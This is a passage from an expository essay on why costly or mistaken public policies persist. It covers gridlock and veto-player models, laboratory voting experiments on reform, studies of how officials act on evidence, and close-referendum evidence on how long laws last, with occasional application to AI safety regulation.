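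The Senate makes no difference here because its position lies between those of the House and the president. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". Adding a court or committee at 60 would change nothing either, but adding one at 80 would extend the gridlock zone to 80. Counting veto points without considering their positions can therefore be misleading.

Now suppose new evidence shows that the danger is smaller than people thought, and each of the three wants a law 15 points weaker than before. The gridlock zone then runs from 15 to 55, so the law at 60 is outside it. But the president, now at 55, will accept nothing below 50, so the law becomes only a little weaker before it sticks again. A law that started at 50 would not move, because it would already be inside the new zone.

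If the evidence persuades only the House and the Senate, the law stays unchanged even if both now want to abolish it, because the president is still at 70 and blocks every reduction. The average opinion matters much less than the opinion of the most committed supporter with a veto. For an AI safety rule, that supporter could be one president or one committee that still believes in the danger after most experts have stopped worrying about it.

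American rules are more complicated. Ending a filibuster (a minority's power to keep debate going) takes 60 of the 100 senators for most bills, and overriding a president's veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Nyhan (2010) explains that the important players are therefore the senator who casts the deciding vote on ending a filibuster and the legislator who casts the deciding vote on an override. This version of the model comes from Keith Krehbiel's book *Pivotal Politics*. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the book argues that gridlock is normal even when one party controls both Congress and the presidency.

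The evidence for the theory is mixed. The theory implies that Congress should pass fewer major laws when the gridlock zone is wide, but earlier studies found little support for this. Gray and Jenkins (2017), in *Pivotal Politics and the ideological content of Landmark Laws*, separated laws that divide people along ideological lines from those that don't. When the zone was wider, Congress passed fewer ideological laws, as predicted, but more of the others. Perhaps Congress turns to less divisive subjects when it is deadlocked on the rest. If so, whether legislators could repeal a mistaken AI rule would depend a lot on whether AI had become a partisan issue.

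Changing the voting rule can end a deadlock. Tsebelis gives the example of the European Union, whose members agreed in the 1987 Single European Act to decide many questions by a large majority instead of unanimously. They then passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years. But the governments had also decided they wanted a single market, so the new voting rule was not the only cause.

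### Choosing a policy because it is easier to repeal

*Gridlock and inefficient policy instruments* (Austen-Smith, Dziuda and colleagues, 2019) shows that legislators who expect gridlock may deliberately choose a worse policy because it will be easier to repeal.

In this example, two parties must both agree to any change. Party L likes regulation more than party R does. They can limit pollution with a tax, which is efficient, or with detailed rules for each factory, which are worse for both parties. The benefits of regulation are high this year, but everyone knows that a downturn next year will make them too small to satisfy R. The table gives an example of what each policy is worth to each party, where no policy is worth 0.

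| | Party L | Party R |
|---|---|---|
| Tax, this year | 13 | 5 |
| Factory rules, this year | 9 | 4 |
| Tax, next year | 2 | −6 |
| Factory rules, next year | −2 | −7 |

Both parties prefer the tax to the rules in both years. But if they adopt the tax now, L will refuse to repeal it next year, because it will still be worth 2 to L. Over the two years, R would get 5 − 6 = −1, so R rejects the tax.

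The factory rules are different because even L will want to get rid of them next year. If L makes the proposal then, it will propose replacing the rules with the tax, and R will agree because −6 is better than −7. If R does, it will propose repeal, and L will agree because 0 is better than −2. Each is equally likely to propose, so R expects 4 − 3 = 1 over the two years and accepts the rules, while L expects 9 + 1 = 10. Both do better than they would with no policy, but only because the rules will be bad enough for L to give them up.

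In Acemoglu and colleagues' model of bureaucracy, by contrast, waste helps a policy survive because the waste is extra pay for bureaucrats, who vote to keep it. The waste in the factory rules benefits neither party. How easy an inefficient rule is to repeal may depend largely on whether anyone earns money from the inefficiency.

Austen-Smith and colleagues expect legislators to choose inefficient instruments more often when conditions change quickly and when the parties disagree moderately. Parties that nearly agree can count on each other to repeal the efficient policy when the time comes, and parties that are very far apart won't agree to repeal either policy. In the model, legislators can't make side payments or enforceable agreements to repeal a policy under specified conditions. Austen-Smith and colleagues also give an example in which legislators still choose the inefficient policy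 when sunset clauses are available, even though a sunset clause would seem to solve the problem more efficiently.

The main illustration is American climate policy. In 2008 the conservative commentator Jim Manzi warned that a carbon tax would probably be a "one-way door". Congress didn't adopt one, the Obama administration regulated power plants directly in 2015, and the next administration began repealing the regulations. The example is weaker than it looks, because the Obama administration issued the regulations on its own authority rather than through a bargain between the two parties in Congress. A later administration could therefore try to remove them without a new law, which alone could explain why they were easier to attack than a tax would have been.

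### When reversal should come

A recession would affect an expensive policy differently in each of these models. In the war of attrition, it brings reform forward if it raises the losses from delay by more than it raises the stakes. In the model that places the House and the president on a line, it has no effect unless it changes the mind of whoever is blocking repeal. In Fernandez and Rodrik's first example, it would have to make the old policy more than 0.067 worse for each of the 60 people who voted no. They would then support reform even without knowing how they would fare individually.

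A trial repeal in one region should help most where people don't know who would gain. It would do little to settle a dispute over who should bear the losses. People might also learn less from it than they hope, because few workers will retrain or move for a change they expect to be temporary.

Elections matter in the war of attrition model because they can show which side is stronger, so both sides have reason to wait just before one and to settle soon after. The raw averages in Alesina and colleagues' data fit this pattern. After a crisis, deficits fell by 0.17 percentage points of GDP in years with an election for the executive and by 1.35 points in other years. Where veto points block repeal, an election brings repeal only if it replaces the person who was blocking it, so the policy could survive even a landslide. If investment protects the policy, as in Coate and Morris's model, repeal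 should become easier as the investments wear out, whoever wins the election.

What happens after a repeal could also help distinguish these explanations. If people opposed the repeal only because they didn't know how they would fare, much of the opposition should disappear once they find out. A repeal that a court or a foreign lender imposed could then become popular and last. The losers of a war of attrition, by contrast, knew what they were resisting and may try to reopen the settlement when they regain power. French conservatives passed a tax bill in March 1924, but the left won the election that spring and the budget was soon in trouble again.

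## Experiments on how voters and officials respond to better options

In a real legislature, investment, uncertainty and veto points may all protect a costly policy at once, and people disagree about whether the proposed reform is better. Experimenters can avoid both problems by testing one explanation at a time and setting the payoffs so that the reform is better.

### Voting when nobody knows who will gain

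In *Testing Political Economy Models of Reform in the Laboratory* (2003) and *Uncertainty and Resistance to Reform in Laboratory Participation Games* (2005), Cason and Mui tested Fernandez and Rodrik's argument that voters reject good reforms because they don't know who will gain. They made voting costly, which gave each player a reason to abstain and rely on others on the same side to vote. Uncertainty still made reform less common. A higher cost of voting reduced turnout in both the majority and the minority. This result fits a model in which people sometimes make mistakes, but not the standard prediction for perfectly rational players.

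Paetzel, Sausgruber and Traub (2014), in *Social Preferences and Voting on Reform*, found much weaker resistance. Their 320 participants at the University of Bremen voted in groups of five, with 16 groups in each of four treatments. Everyone started with 240 points, worth €9.60, and the reform raised the group's total from 1,200 points to 1,440.

In the treatment closest to Fernandez and Rodrik's first example, two players knew they would gain 126 points each. The other three knew that one of them would also gain 126 and the other two would lose 69 each, but not which one would gain. Each of the three therefore expected to lose 4 points on average, and if they cared only about their own pay, they would vote the reform down by three to two. A second treatment offered the same reform, but everyone knew who would gain. The remaining two treatments offered a reform that would benefit only two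 of the five players, one with uncertainty about who would gain and one without. Each group voted twice, and only the second result counted for payment.

| Players who gain | Do they know in advance? | Groups passing the reform, first vote | Groups passing it, second vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | Yes | 12 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| 3 of 5 | No | 10 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| 2 of 5 | Yes | 4 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
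| 2 of 5 | No | 8 of 16 | 2 of 16 |

If everyone had voted in their own interest, the second row would have been zero. Paetzel and colleagues think the reform passed so often because some people will vote against their own interests to make the group richer. Participants who gave up more money to raise the group's total in a separate task were also more likely to vote for a reform that would probably cost them something. A smaller number of people voted against a reform that would benefit them. In the first vote, 13 of the 128 players who were certain to gain voted no, and these tended to be people who disliked being better off than others.

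This was a mild test, though, because the expected loss of 4 points (16 cents) was about a thirtieth of the possible gain. In Fernandez and Rodrik's example, it is a third. With only 16 groups in each treatment, the difference between 8 and 12 final approvals could also easily be due to chance, so uncertainty may have blocked some reforms in this experiment too.

Paetzel and colleagues calculate that a reform could pass in a large electorate even with 1.82 losers for every gainer. That seems too optimistic. They count 54 votes for reform by prospective losers as public-spirited, but 31 of those came from the treatment in which the uncertain players expected to gain about 4 points on average, so self-interest would explain them. Without that treatment's prospective losers, the figure falls to about 1.24.

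The experiment gives clearer support to Fernandez and Rodrik's claim about repeal. When only two of five would gain but nobody knew who the second gainer would be, eight groups passed the reform, and seven of them repealed it once they found out. By contrast, the six groups that had rejected the reform with three gainers learned nothing new before the second vote, and all six rejected it again.

### Overlooking how other people will adapt

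Voters can also reject a reform that is certain to make all of them better off. *The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster, 2017) reports an experiment in which 768 students at Berkeley and Brown University played a prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 9 points each if both cooperate and 5 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 11 and the other player gets 3. Defecting earns a player 2 more points whatever the other does, so most people defect and end up with 5.

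After five rounds, the students could vote for a tax of 1 point on cooperating and 4 points on defecting. The tax lowers every payoff, but cooperating now earns 1 point more than defecting, so nearly everyone cooperates and gets 8 points. Students who played the taxed game after a vote earned 7.74 points a round on average, compared with 5.90 for those who played the original game, a difference of $3.07 over five rounds.

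Even so, 53.6 percent voted for the original game. To see why, let q be the chance that the other player cooperates in the original game and r the chance in the taxed game. A student who defects in the first and cooperates in the second expects

original game: 5 + 6q  taxed game: 2 + 6r

The taxed game is therefore better if r is more than 50 percentage points higher than q. When a computer assigned the games at random, cooperation was 16 percent in the original game and 92 percent in the taxed one, a difference of 76 points. But students who had started with the original game expected a difference of only 35 points on average. They understood the tax itself but underestimated how much it would change other people's behavior.

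People who are bad at predicting others might also vote badly for some other reason, so Dal Bó and colleagues ran a second experiment with 192 students in which they changed the predictions directly, by showing students real results from earlier groups. Some students saw results in which half the players had cooperated in each game, and 76 percent of them voted for the original game. Others saw results in which 17 percent had cooperated in the original game and 83 percent in the taxed one, and slightly under 42 percent of them voted for the original game. Changing the information students saw about other people's behavior therefore changed about a third of the votes.

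Experience also helped some voters, but not all of them. In a treatment with a vote before each of the last five rounds, support for the original game fell from 50.8 percent to 28.3 percent. Most of the voters who still wanted the original game at the end had played the taxed game, and 72 percent of that group had personally seen a large enough difference in cooperation to justify switching.

Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that the same mistake makes voters reluctant to lift rent controls. Tenants can easily picture a higher rent, but the benefit depends on builders putting up more housing in response. The mistake can also endanger a good rule. Voters might see what an AI safety rule costs and assume companies would be just as careful without it.

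### Designing a reform that pessimists will vote for

Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti (2026), in *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy*, asked whether a different reform could win over voters who don't expect others to adapt. They repeated the experiment in Valencia and added "priority policies", which reward people who cooperate when others don't. Some countries similarly move registered organ donors up the waiting list if they need an organ. Once everyone registers, donors lose this advantage, but more organs are available for everyone.

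Of 1,104 participants in all, 120 voted on each of the three reforms below. The payoffs are in points.

| | Original game | Tax | Tax and priority | Priority only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| You cooperate, the other defects | 3 | 2 | 7 | 11 |
| You defect, the other cooperates | 11 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Both defect | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Voted to keep the original game | – | 72.5% | 58.3% | 30% |

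With the tax alone, someone who cooperates could end up with only 2 points. Adding the priority rule guarantees them at least 7, and priority alone guarantees at least 9, so a voter can see that the reform is a good deal without having to trust anyone. The priority-only version also dropped the tax and offered a bigger reward, so the fall in votes against, from 58.3 to 30 percent, doesn't isolate the effect of any one change. After five rounds of a game that mostly earned them 5 points, 30 percent still voted against one in which they could guarantee themselves 9.

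Opposition to the plain tax was about 20 points higher than among the American students who voted under the same rule. Ghidoni and colleagues suspect this is because they recruited at a large public university and Dal Bó and colleagues at two highly selective ones. In line with this, *Cognitive Abilities and the Demand for Bad Policy* (Nunnari, Proto and Rustichini, 2024) found more support for efficient reforms among people with higher cognitive ability, and among people who thought their fellow citizens would understand the reform. The mistake may therefore be more common in a real electorate than among students. But real voters also hear from campaigners and journalists who can explain how people will adapt, though some would rather exploit the confusion.

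When the Valencia participants voted again after five more rounds, opposition to the two taxed reforms had dropped by 13 to 18 percentage points. Among people who had originally voted for the old game, those who then played under a reform raised their estimate of how many others would cooperate by about 15 points. Those who kept playing the old game hardly changed their view of the reform. This is another reason to try a repeal in one region first, as long as voters elsewhere can see how people there respond.

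### Attachment to what already exists

A simpler explanation for all these votes would be that people prefer whatever they already have. Samuelson and Zeckhauser named this tendency status quo bias in 1988. They gave people hypothetical choices and found that an option became more popular when they described it as the existing arrangement.

Two of the voting experiments directly tested whether people reject the better policy because they are attached to the status quo. Dal Bó and colleagues had some students start with the taxed game, so that anyone attached to the status quo would vote to keep the better policy. Half of them voted for the original game, compared with 53 percent of those who started with the original game and voted under the same rule, a difference well within chance. Ghidoni and colleagues ran the same test with the tax-and-priority reform, and 60.8 percent of those who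 started with the reform voted to abandon it, compared with 58.3 percent of those who started without it and voted against adopting it.

So attachment to the existing policy probably doesn't drive the votes in these games, although other mistakes could hide a small bias. Attachment may be stronger outside the laboratory, because five rounds of an abstract game give people little time to form habits or to start thinking of a rule as part of how their country works.

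Fischbacher and Schudy (2010) propose that legislators may also turn down a comprehensive reform because they trust each other enough to trade votes afterwards, even without enforceable promises. Voters may lose patience with institutions that block a reform. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Can political gridlock undermine checks and balances?* (Forteza, Mussio and Pereyra, 2020), participants chose between decision rules with and without a legislature that could stop the executive. They were more likely to weaken the legislature when it was blocking a reform. Voters may therefore weaken a veto point that protects an unpopular policy for too long, which would also endanger any good policies it protects.

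### How officials read evidence

Most voters never read policy evaluations, but officials are supposed to. For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Vivalt and Coville worked with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank to show study results to policymakers, practitioners and researchers, including 180 people at workshops. The policymakers started out more optimistic and more certain about development programs than the other two groups, although they said they knew less about the programs. Participants changed their minds more after good news than after bad. They also paid little attention to how precise a result was. An estimated benefit of 5 points, give or take 1, should change people's views much more than an estimate of 5, give or take 10.

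If officials generally react this way, they will be slower to accept that a program has failed than that it has worked. Other evidence on this is mixed. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) asked 764 Brazilian municipal officials, most of them mayors, to predict how much an early childhood program would raise test scores, then showed many of them the result of a real trial. On average, the officials moved their predictions towards the result, and moved them further when the trial was large. They reacted about equally to good and bad news, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest difference. About a quarter didn't change their predictions.

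The officials were also willing to give up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to see the result of one trial. The tickets came from the experiment, not the town's budget, but the choice suggests that they were curious.

In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri tested staff of the World Bank and of Britain's Department for International Development, and found that they interpreted data in ways that suited their ideology. Their decisions also changed depending on whether the same outcomes were presented as losses or as gains. *The Biases of Policymakers* reports that staff of the same two organizations were also sensitive to sunk costs, meaning money already spent that no decision can recover. Unlike the firm in Coate and Morris's model, an official influenced by sunk costs might keep an expensive program going even if closing it cost nothing.

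### From evidence to action

In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues tested whether officials act on research they learn about. They followed 1,818 Brazilian mayors who attended a national convention, and invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session about research on reminder letters to taxpayers, which are cheap and make people more likely to pay. Of those invited, 37.9 percent came. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their town was sending such letters. Among towns whose mayors were not invited, 32 percent were sending them, and attending the session raised the chance by 10 percentage points.

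That is a large effect for a 45-minute session, but more than half of the towns whose mayors heard the evidence still weren't sending the letters afterward. The gain was only about 4 points across everyone invited, including those who stayed away. The session also recommended a particular policy, so some mayors may have acted on the recommendation and not on the research behind it. Mayors who couldn't run again were as likely to adopt the letters as those who could, so hopes of re-election don't seem to have been the motive.

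American cities had better evidence but acted on it less. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up with 30 cities that had run 73 randomized trials with a national "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes such as the wording of a letter. The cities had tested the changes on their own residents, but they adopted 27 percent of them, about 20 of the 73.

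How well a change had worked made little difference to whether a city adopted it. *The illusion of evidence-based nudges* (Collins, 2024) quotes figures from the study showing that cities adopted 25 percent of the changes whose estimated effect was negative. Having a more capable administration also made little difference. The most important factor was whether the trial had altered a message the city already sent or created a new one, and changes to existing messages were much more likely to last.

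DellaVigna and colleagues found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send, so the cost of printing and posting new letters probably doesn't explain it. They attribute it to organizational inertia. If a city changes the wording of its annual tax notice, next year's notice will probably keep the new wording unless somebody changes it back, but a new message goes out again only if somebody remembers it, argues for it and adds it to the schedule. Experts and practitioners whom the researchers asked to predict the results overestimated how much evidence would matter.

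The two field studies are compatible. The Brazilian mayors had the power to act, and an association they trusted brought them a simple proposal. In the American cities, often nobody was responsible for acting on the results after a trial ended. Evidence can change a decision when someone is making one, but an organization can go for years without deciding anything about most of what it does.

### Larger policies

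When a city rewords a letter, nobody loses a job or an investment, and no company or union campaigns to keep the old wording. The cities still left about three quarters of the tested changes unused, so inertia alone can stop an improvement that has no organized opponents. A prison system is protected by inertia and also by groups with a stake in keeping it, and an AI licensing law might gain similar defenders.

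However, large policies are harder to overlook than small trials. A busy city department can forget a reminder letter, but a prison budget comes before legislators every year, and a costly licence gives companies a reason to keep complaining. Inertia may therefore matter less for such policies, and lobbying more. Voters with more than $3 at stake might also think harder, or at least listen to people who have. The experiments can't show the net effect of these differences, because none of them involved a lobby or a policy that people had built their lives around.

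The city and mayor studies also looked at whether governments adopted something new, not whether they got rid of something old. DellaVigna and colleagues' explanation implies that removal is harder, since a policy already in the routine continues when nobody acts. It also implies that the parts of a policy that are regularly revised are easier to correct. If an AI regulator already revised its test standards every year, new evidence could go into the next revision, but abolishing the licence requirement would require someone to write a new bill.

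## Close votes as a test of whether past decisions bind the present

Referendums that end in near ties come close to an experiment no researcher could run, which would give a law to half the states at random and check a hundred years later which states have it. They also involve real laws that people's money and careers depend on.

### Why near ties are comparable

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether approving a policy in 1950 affects whether it is in force today. Comparing every measure that passed with every measure that failed would mislead them. The state would probably have a measure that won 70 percent of the vote by now even without the 1950 vote, and a measure that won 30 percent would probably not be law today in any case. Much of the difference between the two groups today would come from longstanding differences in public support.

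A measure that won 50.5 percent of the vote was about as popular as one that won 49.5 percent, and rain on election day could have decided which of them passed. But only the first became law. If the states that narrowly approved such measures still differ decades later from those that narrowly rejected them, the vote itself is the most likely reason. Economists call this method regression discontinuity.

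Because exact ties are rare, researchers fit a curve to the results on each side of the threshold and measure the jump between them. If m is the margin (the yes share minus the share needed to pass), then

effect of passing = share in force just above m = 0 − share in force just below m = 0

For example, suppose 10 percent of measures that lost by 20 points are now in force, and this share rises steadily to 35 percent among those that barely lost. Among measures that passed, the share rises from 75 percent for those that barely won to 95 percent for those that won by 20 points. The effect of passing is 75 − 35 = 40 percentage points. Comparing the average winner with the average loser would give about 62, because it would also count the difference in popularity.

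The method fails if something else changes at the threshold, or if somebody can push results just over it. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, checked for both problems in local referendums on preserving open land. Towns that narrowly passed a measure were similar in income and education to towns that narrowly rejected one, and results did not cluster suspiciously just above the threshold. A conventional comparison gave estimates that differed from the close-vote estimates by a factor of about ten.

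Other researchers have used the same reasoning to study elections for office. *Credibility and Policy Convergence* applies it to US House races between 1946 and 1994, treating which party wins a close race as a matter of luck. LSE's *Elections have big consequences that last for decades* describes how a legislator who barely wins may be re-elected many times and keep voting the same way. If the effects of a narrow referendum last as long, they must have another cause, because laws don't face re-election.

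### More than 800 state policies

In *Persistence in policy* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff, then an economist at Stanford, traced the history of more than 800 American state policies that had been the subject of close referendums since 1900. A vote counted as close if it fell within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. California's proposed tax on billionaires' assets would fall just outside this range, because voters rejected it by 53 to 47 percent in November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California nixed a billionaire tax* (2026).

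Freitas-Groff found that passing a referendum made a policy more than 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or 100 years later. In *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?* (2023), a summary of the paper, he reports that just under 80 percent of policies that barely passed were in force after a century, compared with just under 40 percent of those that barely failed. Many of the failed policies passed in the first few years or decades after their defeat, but few passed later.

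Freitas-Groff rated each policy's importance on a five-point scale and collected official forecasts of its effect on the budget. Neither made a difference to persistence, which suggests that the effect does not come mainly from trivial laws that nobody bothers to repeal. Leaving out policies that had arguably become obsolete made the effect larger, because states often repeal such laws. The results were similar across subjects and for left-wing and right-wing policies.

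Freitas-Groff found roughly similar persistence beyond state referendums, in bills before Congress, laws passed by state legislatures and referendums abroad. This evidence is weaker because the samples are much smaller and cover fewer years. For state legislation, he also had to compare states that adopted a law with similar states that hadn't, which is less convincing than comparing narrow wins with narrow losses.

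Freitas-Groff chose a poor example of persistence when he announced the paper. He pointed out that Oregon has an income tax and Washington doesn't, seemingly because of choices made nearly a century ago. But Washington's voters approved an income tax in 1932, and a court struck it down. According to Ballotpedia, 70 percent of voters then rejected another in 1944, and 64 percent rejected one in 2010. The court looks more important here than any close vote, and the later defeats suggest that most voters didn't want the tax anyway.

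Washington voters have since changed course, voting 58 to 42 percent in November 2026 to keep a new 9.9 percent tax on incomes above $1 million. Greenstone reports in *WA millionaires tax supporters claim victory as repeal effort concedes* that the state supreme court will probably decide in 2027 whether the tax is legal.

### How many extra years a vote buys

To turn these results into years, add up the gap between the two groups for every year after the vote. If passing a policy raises its chance of being in force by 40 percentage points in a given year, it adds 0.4 of a year on average. Over a century, a gap of at least 0.4 adds at least

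0.4 × 100 = 40 years

The true figure for the first century is higher, because the gap starts near 100 points and falls gradually. Freitas-Groff puts the half-life of the effect at about 50 years. If the gap is at least 50 points for the first 50 years and at least 40 for the next 50, the total for the century is at least 45 years.

Charities that fund political campaigns have usually assumed much shorter effects. According to Freitas-Groff, they typically treat a victory as worth about five extra years of the policy, on the grounds that it would soon have passed anyway. One report on ballot initiatives assumed four. If a law does $1 million of good a year, five extra years are worth $5 million and forty are worth $40 million, so a $10 million campaign would be worth funding only on the longer figure. The same arithmetic applies to a law that does $1 million of harm a year.

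Freitas-Groff goes further and suggests that the average is probably at least 100 extra years, because the gap shrinks more slowly as time passes. If it fell to 40 percent of its starting size in the first century, it should still be well above 16 percent (40 percent of 40 percent) after the second. The table shows how much the total depends on that assumption, if the first century contributes 40 years.

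| What happens after year 100 | Gap at year 200 | Total extra years |
|---|---|---|
| The policy no longer matters | – | 40 |
| The gap shrinks by 60 percent per century | 16 points | about 84 |
| The gap shrinks by 20 percent per century | 32 points | about 220 |

Nobody has observed any of these later years. Even the 100-year estimate can only come from votes held by the early 1920s, when state governments did much less than they do now. Unlike the claim of 40 years, which rests on data, the claim of 100 or more rests largely on extrapolation.

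The extension also matters only to people who value the distant future about as much as the present. At a 5 percent discount rate, receiving a dollar a year for the second fifty years after a vote is worth about 9 percent as much as receiving it for the first fifty.

Vasco Grilo, commenting on the summary, objected that charities may deliberately choose a short period. A law can stay on the books after it has stopped doing anything useful, or the losing side may achieve much the same result another way. An analyst can allow for this by reducing the benefit per year or by counting fewer years. Freitas-Groff accepted the point and said he could see using 50 to 100 years instead of the 150 or so that his results seemed to imply, but he still thought five or ten was far too low.

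That seems right for most laws, but less so for rules about a fast-moving technology. Freitas-Groff notes that a policy against an existential risk might stop mattering because something else removes the risk. An AI licensing rule would then do good for a shorter time, but it could keep costing money for as long as it stayed in force.

In a revised version of the paper, Freitas-Groff simulated policies with more than 55 percent support and found about 25 percent less persistence after a century, since popular policies are more likely to pass eventually. That would reduce a gap of 40 points to 30. But the main estimate may understate what a campaign achieves if nobody else would have put the policy on the ballot, because the policies that barely failed already had backers who could try again. Freitas-Groff estimates that a successful campaign has an effect of around 60 points, although he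 admits that this requires a fairly strong assumption that passing a measure has the same lasting effect on the first attempt as on a later one.

### What the losers do next

Gill and colleagues studied the first few years after a defeat, using 1,640 referendums that 1,031 American municipalities held between 1988 and 2012, mostly to raise money for buying or protecting land. Over the next five years, towns that narrowly rejected a measure held on average 0.47 more referendums on the subject, and passed 0.28 more, than towns that narrowly approved one. Most of the extra referendums, about 0.3 per town, came in the first year.

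Gill and colleagues conclude that initial defeat is "often reversed", which is true but easy to overstate. The winning towns start one approved measure ahead of the towns that lost at first, and are still about 0.72 measures ahead after five years. On average, the towns that lost at first never catch up in funding.

Supporters of failed proposals also don't seem to redesign them much. Across all towns that tried again, those that had lost asked for about 40 percent less money per person than those that had won, but among close votes this difference was smaller and no longer statistically clear. When towns did change their proposals, voters appeared to respond well.

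A town council can put a land purchase back on the ballot fairly easily, and the purchase's supporters know they need only a few more votes. Opponents of a measure that barely passed may not be as persistent. In Freitas-Groff's data, states had dropped a little over 20 percent of the policies they narrowly approved a century earlier, but had adopted almost 40 percent of those they narrowly rejected. That could be because policies gain defenders, or because public opinion was already moving towards many of these proposals when they first reached the ballot.

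### Fading attention

Freitas-Groff argues that policies persist because their salience declines after the vote. Political interest in an issue rises and falls, and a referendum usually happens when interest is unusually high. Interest then returns to normal, most people stop thinking about the policy, whether or not it passed, and nobody works to put it on the ballot again.

This could produce a gap that falls quickly and then levels off. Suppose that in each of the first five years there is a 5 percent chance that the state reverses its position, by repealing what it passed or passing what it rejected. The gap is 59 points after five years. If the chance of reversal then drops to 0.2 percent a year once people lose interest, the gap is still 56 points after 20 years and 40 after 100. If the chance stayed at 5 percent, the gap would be only 12 points after 20 years and would practically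 disappear within a century.

But the curve could have this shape even if interest in each policy stayed constant. Some policies may have determined opponents while others have none. States would then reverse the first kind within a few decades, leaving only laws that nobody had ever much wanted to change. Distinguishing this explanation from fading attention requires separate evidence about how much people cared.

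Freitas-Groff found that policies were less persistent if they received more news coverage before the election season or would directly affect more people, as his explanation predicts. He describes the effect as modest, though. It is also a little hard to reconcile with his finding that a policy's importance and budget cost made no difference, since people presumably pay more attention to expensive policies on average.

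He also found little difference in persistence between states with stricter and looser requirements for getting on the ballot, although he planned to look at this more closely. If policies lasted mainly because of legal obstacles, they should have persisted more in the stricter states. Inertia fits these results better. DellaVigna and colleagues found that American cities failed to adopt most of the improvements they had tested, even when nobody opposed them, and a similar lack of initiative may keep old laws in force.

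### Defenders who rarely have to fight

This explanation differs from Coate and Morris's model, in which a firm invests because of a policy and then pays to keep it. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that policies create their own support over time or change people's minds. Investment also can't easily explain why rejected policies so often stay rejected, since firms don't invest in response to a law that was never passed.

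Close votes are a better test of whether past decisions bind the present than most case histories are. Foster (2024), in *Persistent unilateral action*, argues that a policy may last because the groups behind it were already strong, or because the policy made them stronger. If strong groups get more of their policies adopted and also defend them better, anyone who studies only surviving policies will confuse these two explanations. Supporters of policies that barely passed were about as strong as supporters of policies that barely failed, so any later difference in their strength should be due to the outcome of the vote.

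Still, both explanations can be true. A lobby has to fight only when someone tries to repeal its policy, which rarely happens when few people are paying attention. If someone does try, the lack of attention also helps the lobby, because legislators hear from the companies that would lose and hardly anyone else. A policy could therefore have powerful defenders for fifty years without their doing anything a researcher would notice.

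Most state referendums probably don't cause anyone to build a factory or take a job, so a study of 800 policies could find no overall growth in support even if a few of them created very strong constituencies. *Policy Feedback*, by Béland and colleagues, surveys three decades of research on how policies reshape later politics, and much of that research is about large programs. Settling the matter would require sorting the close votes by how much people invested as a result. Until then, fading attention is the better explanation for the typical policy, and investment may matter for prisons and other policies that support a large industry.

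### A lasting policy and a bad one

Stanford IRISS's short research profile, *Zach Freitas-Groff*, states that such strong persistence implies many policies are "misaligned with social welfare", but Freitas-Groff didn't sort policies by whether they were efficient.

Close votes can suggest how many states have the wrong policy. We can pair each state that narrowly passed a policy with a similar state that narrowly rejected it. If 78 percent of the first group and 38 percent of the second have the policy a century later, then in at least 40 percent of the pairs, only one state has it. If the same policy would be best for both states in a pair, one state in each of those pairs has the wrong policy. That would mean at least 20 percent of the paired states have the wrong policy, mostly because of a few votes cast long ago.

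This doesn't show that those policies are locked in. Similar states may have adapted to different rules, so each would now lose by changing. Some of the choices may also have mattered little, although voters can split evenly over important issues.

The argument applies equally to laws that states don't have. A state that narrowly rejects a good policy may go without it for a century. AI policymakers therefore have to weigh the danger of being stuck with a mistaken safety rule against the danger of rejecting a sound one and not returning to it until after a disaster.

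Freitas-Groff counted a policy as in force if the state had some version of it, but he could have missed looser substitutes. A state that rejects a law on how farmers treat animals might later pass a different law that shrinks the farming industry. He thinks such cases are uncommon, because persistence would otherwise vary more from one subject to another. He also has too few votes on any single subject, such as pollution, to say much about that subject alone.

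Policies that legislators can adjust by degrees seem to persist less. Freitas-Groff found signs of this for taxes, and also found that proposals that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form. Legislators can bargain more easily over a tax rate than over whether to allow something at all. An AI safety law would have many adjustable parts, such as the size of model it covers, the tests it requires and the date it takes effect. It would also probably attract more attention than most state referendums, at least while AI remains a major political issue. Both are reasons to expect less persistence than the 40-point gap suggests, unless the law became so technical that only the companies and the regulator still kept track of it.

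## Survival records of laws, programs and sunset clauses

Most laws and agencies never face a close referendum. To learn how long they usually last, researchers follow large numbers of them from creation and count how many end each year, just as medical researchers track patients' survival after a diagnosis.

### Computing a repeal hazard

The repeal hazard for a given year is the number of policies repealed in that year divided by the number in force at its start. If h₁ is the hazard in the first year of a policy's life, h₂ the hazard in the second, and so on, then

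share lasting t years = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ)

The table shows an invented sample of 100 laws, many so recent that researchers can follow them for only a year or two.

| Year of life | In force at start | Repealed | Repeal hazard | Share lasting to end of year | Too recent to follow further |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 90% | 40 |
| 2 | 50 | 5 | 10% | 81% | 25 |
| 3 | 20 | 1 | 5% | 77% | 19 |

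Seventy-seven percent of the laws last three years, counting only those old enough to face each year's risk of ending. Although 16 of the 100 laws have ended, 84 percent would overstate the three-year survival rate because most of the remaining laws haven't existed for three years yet.

The hazard in the table falls in the third year, which could mean that laws become safer with age or that the vulnerable ones go first. Suppose half of all laws have a hazard of 20 percent a year and the other half 1 percent. The average hazard is 10.5 percent at first. After ten years most of the vulnerable laws are gone and the average is down to 3 percent, although no individual law has become safer. The close votes that Freitas-Groff studied are better evidence on whether a law's adoption is what made it last.

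### Are government agencies immortal?

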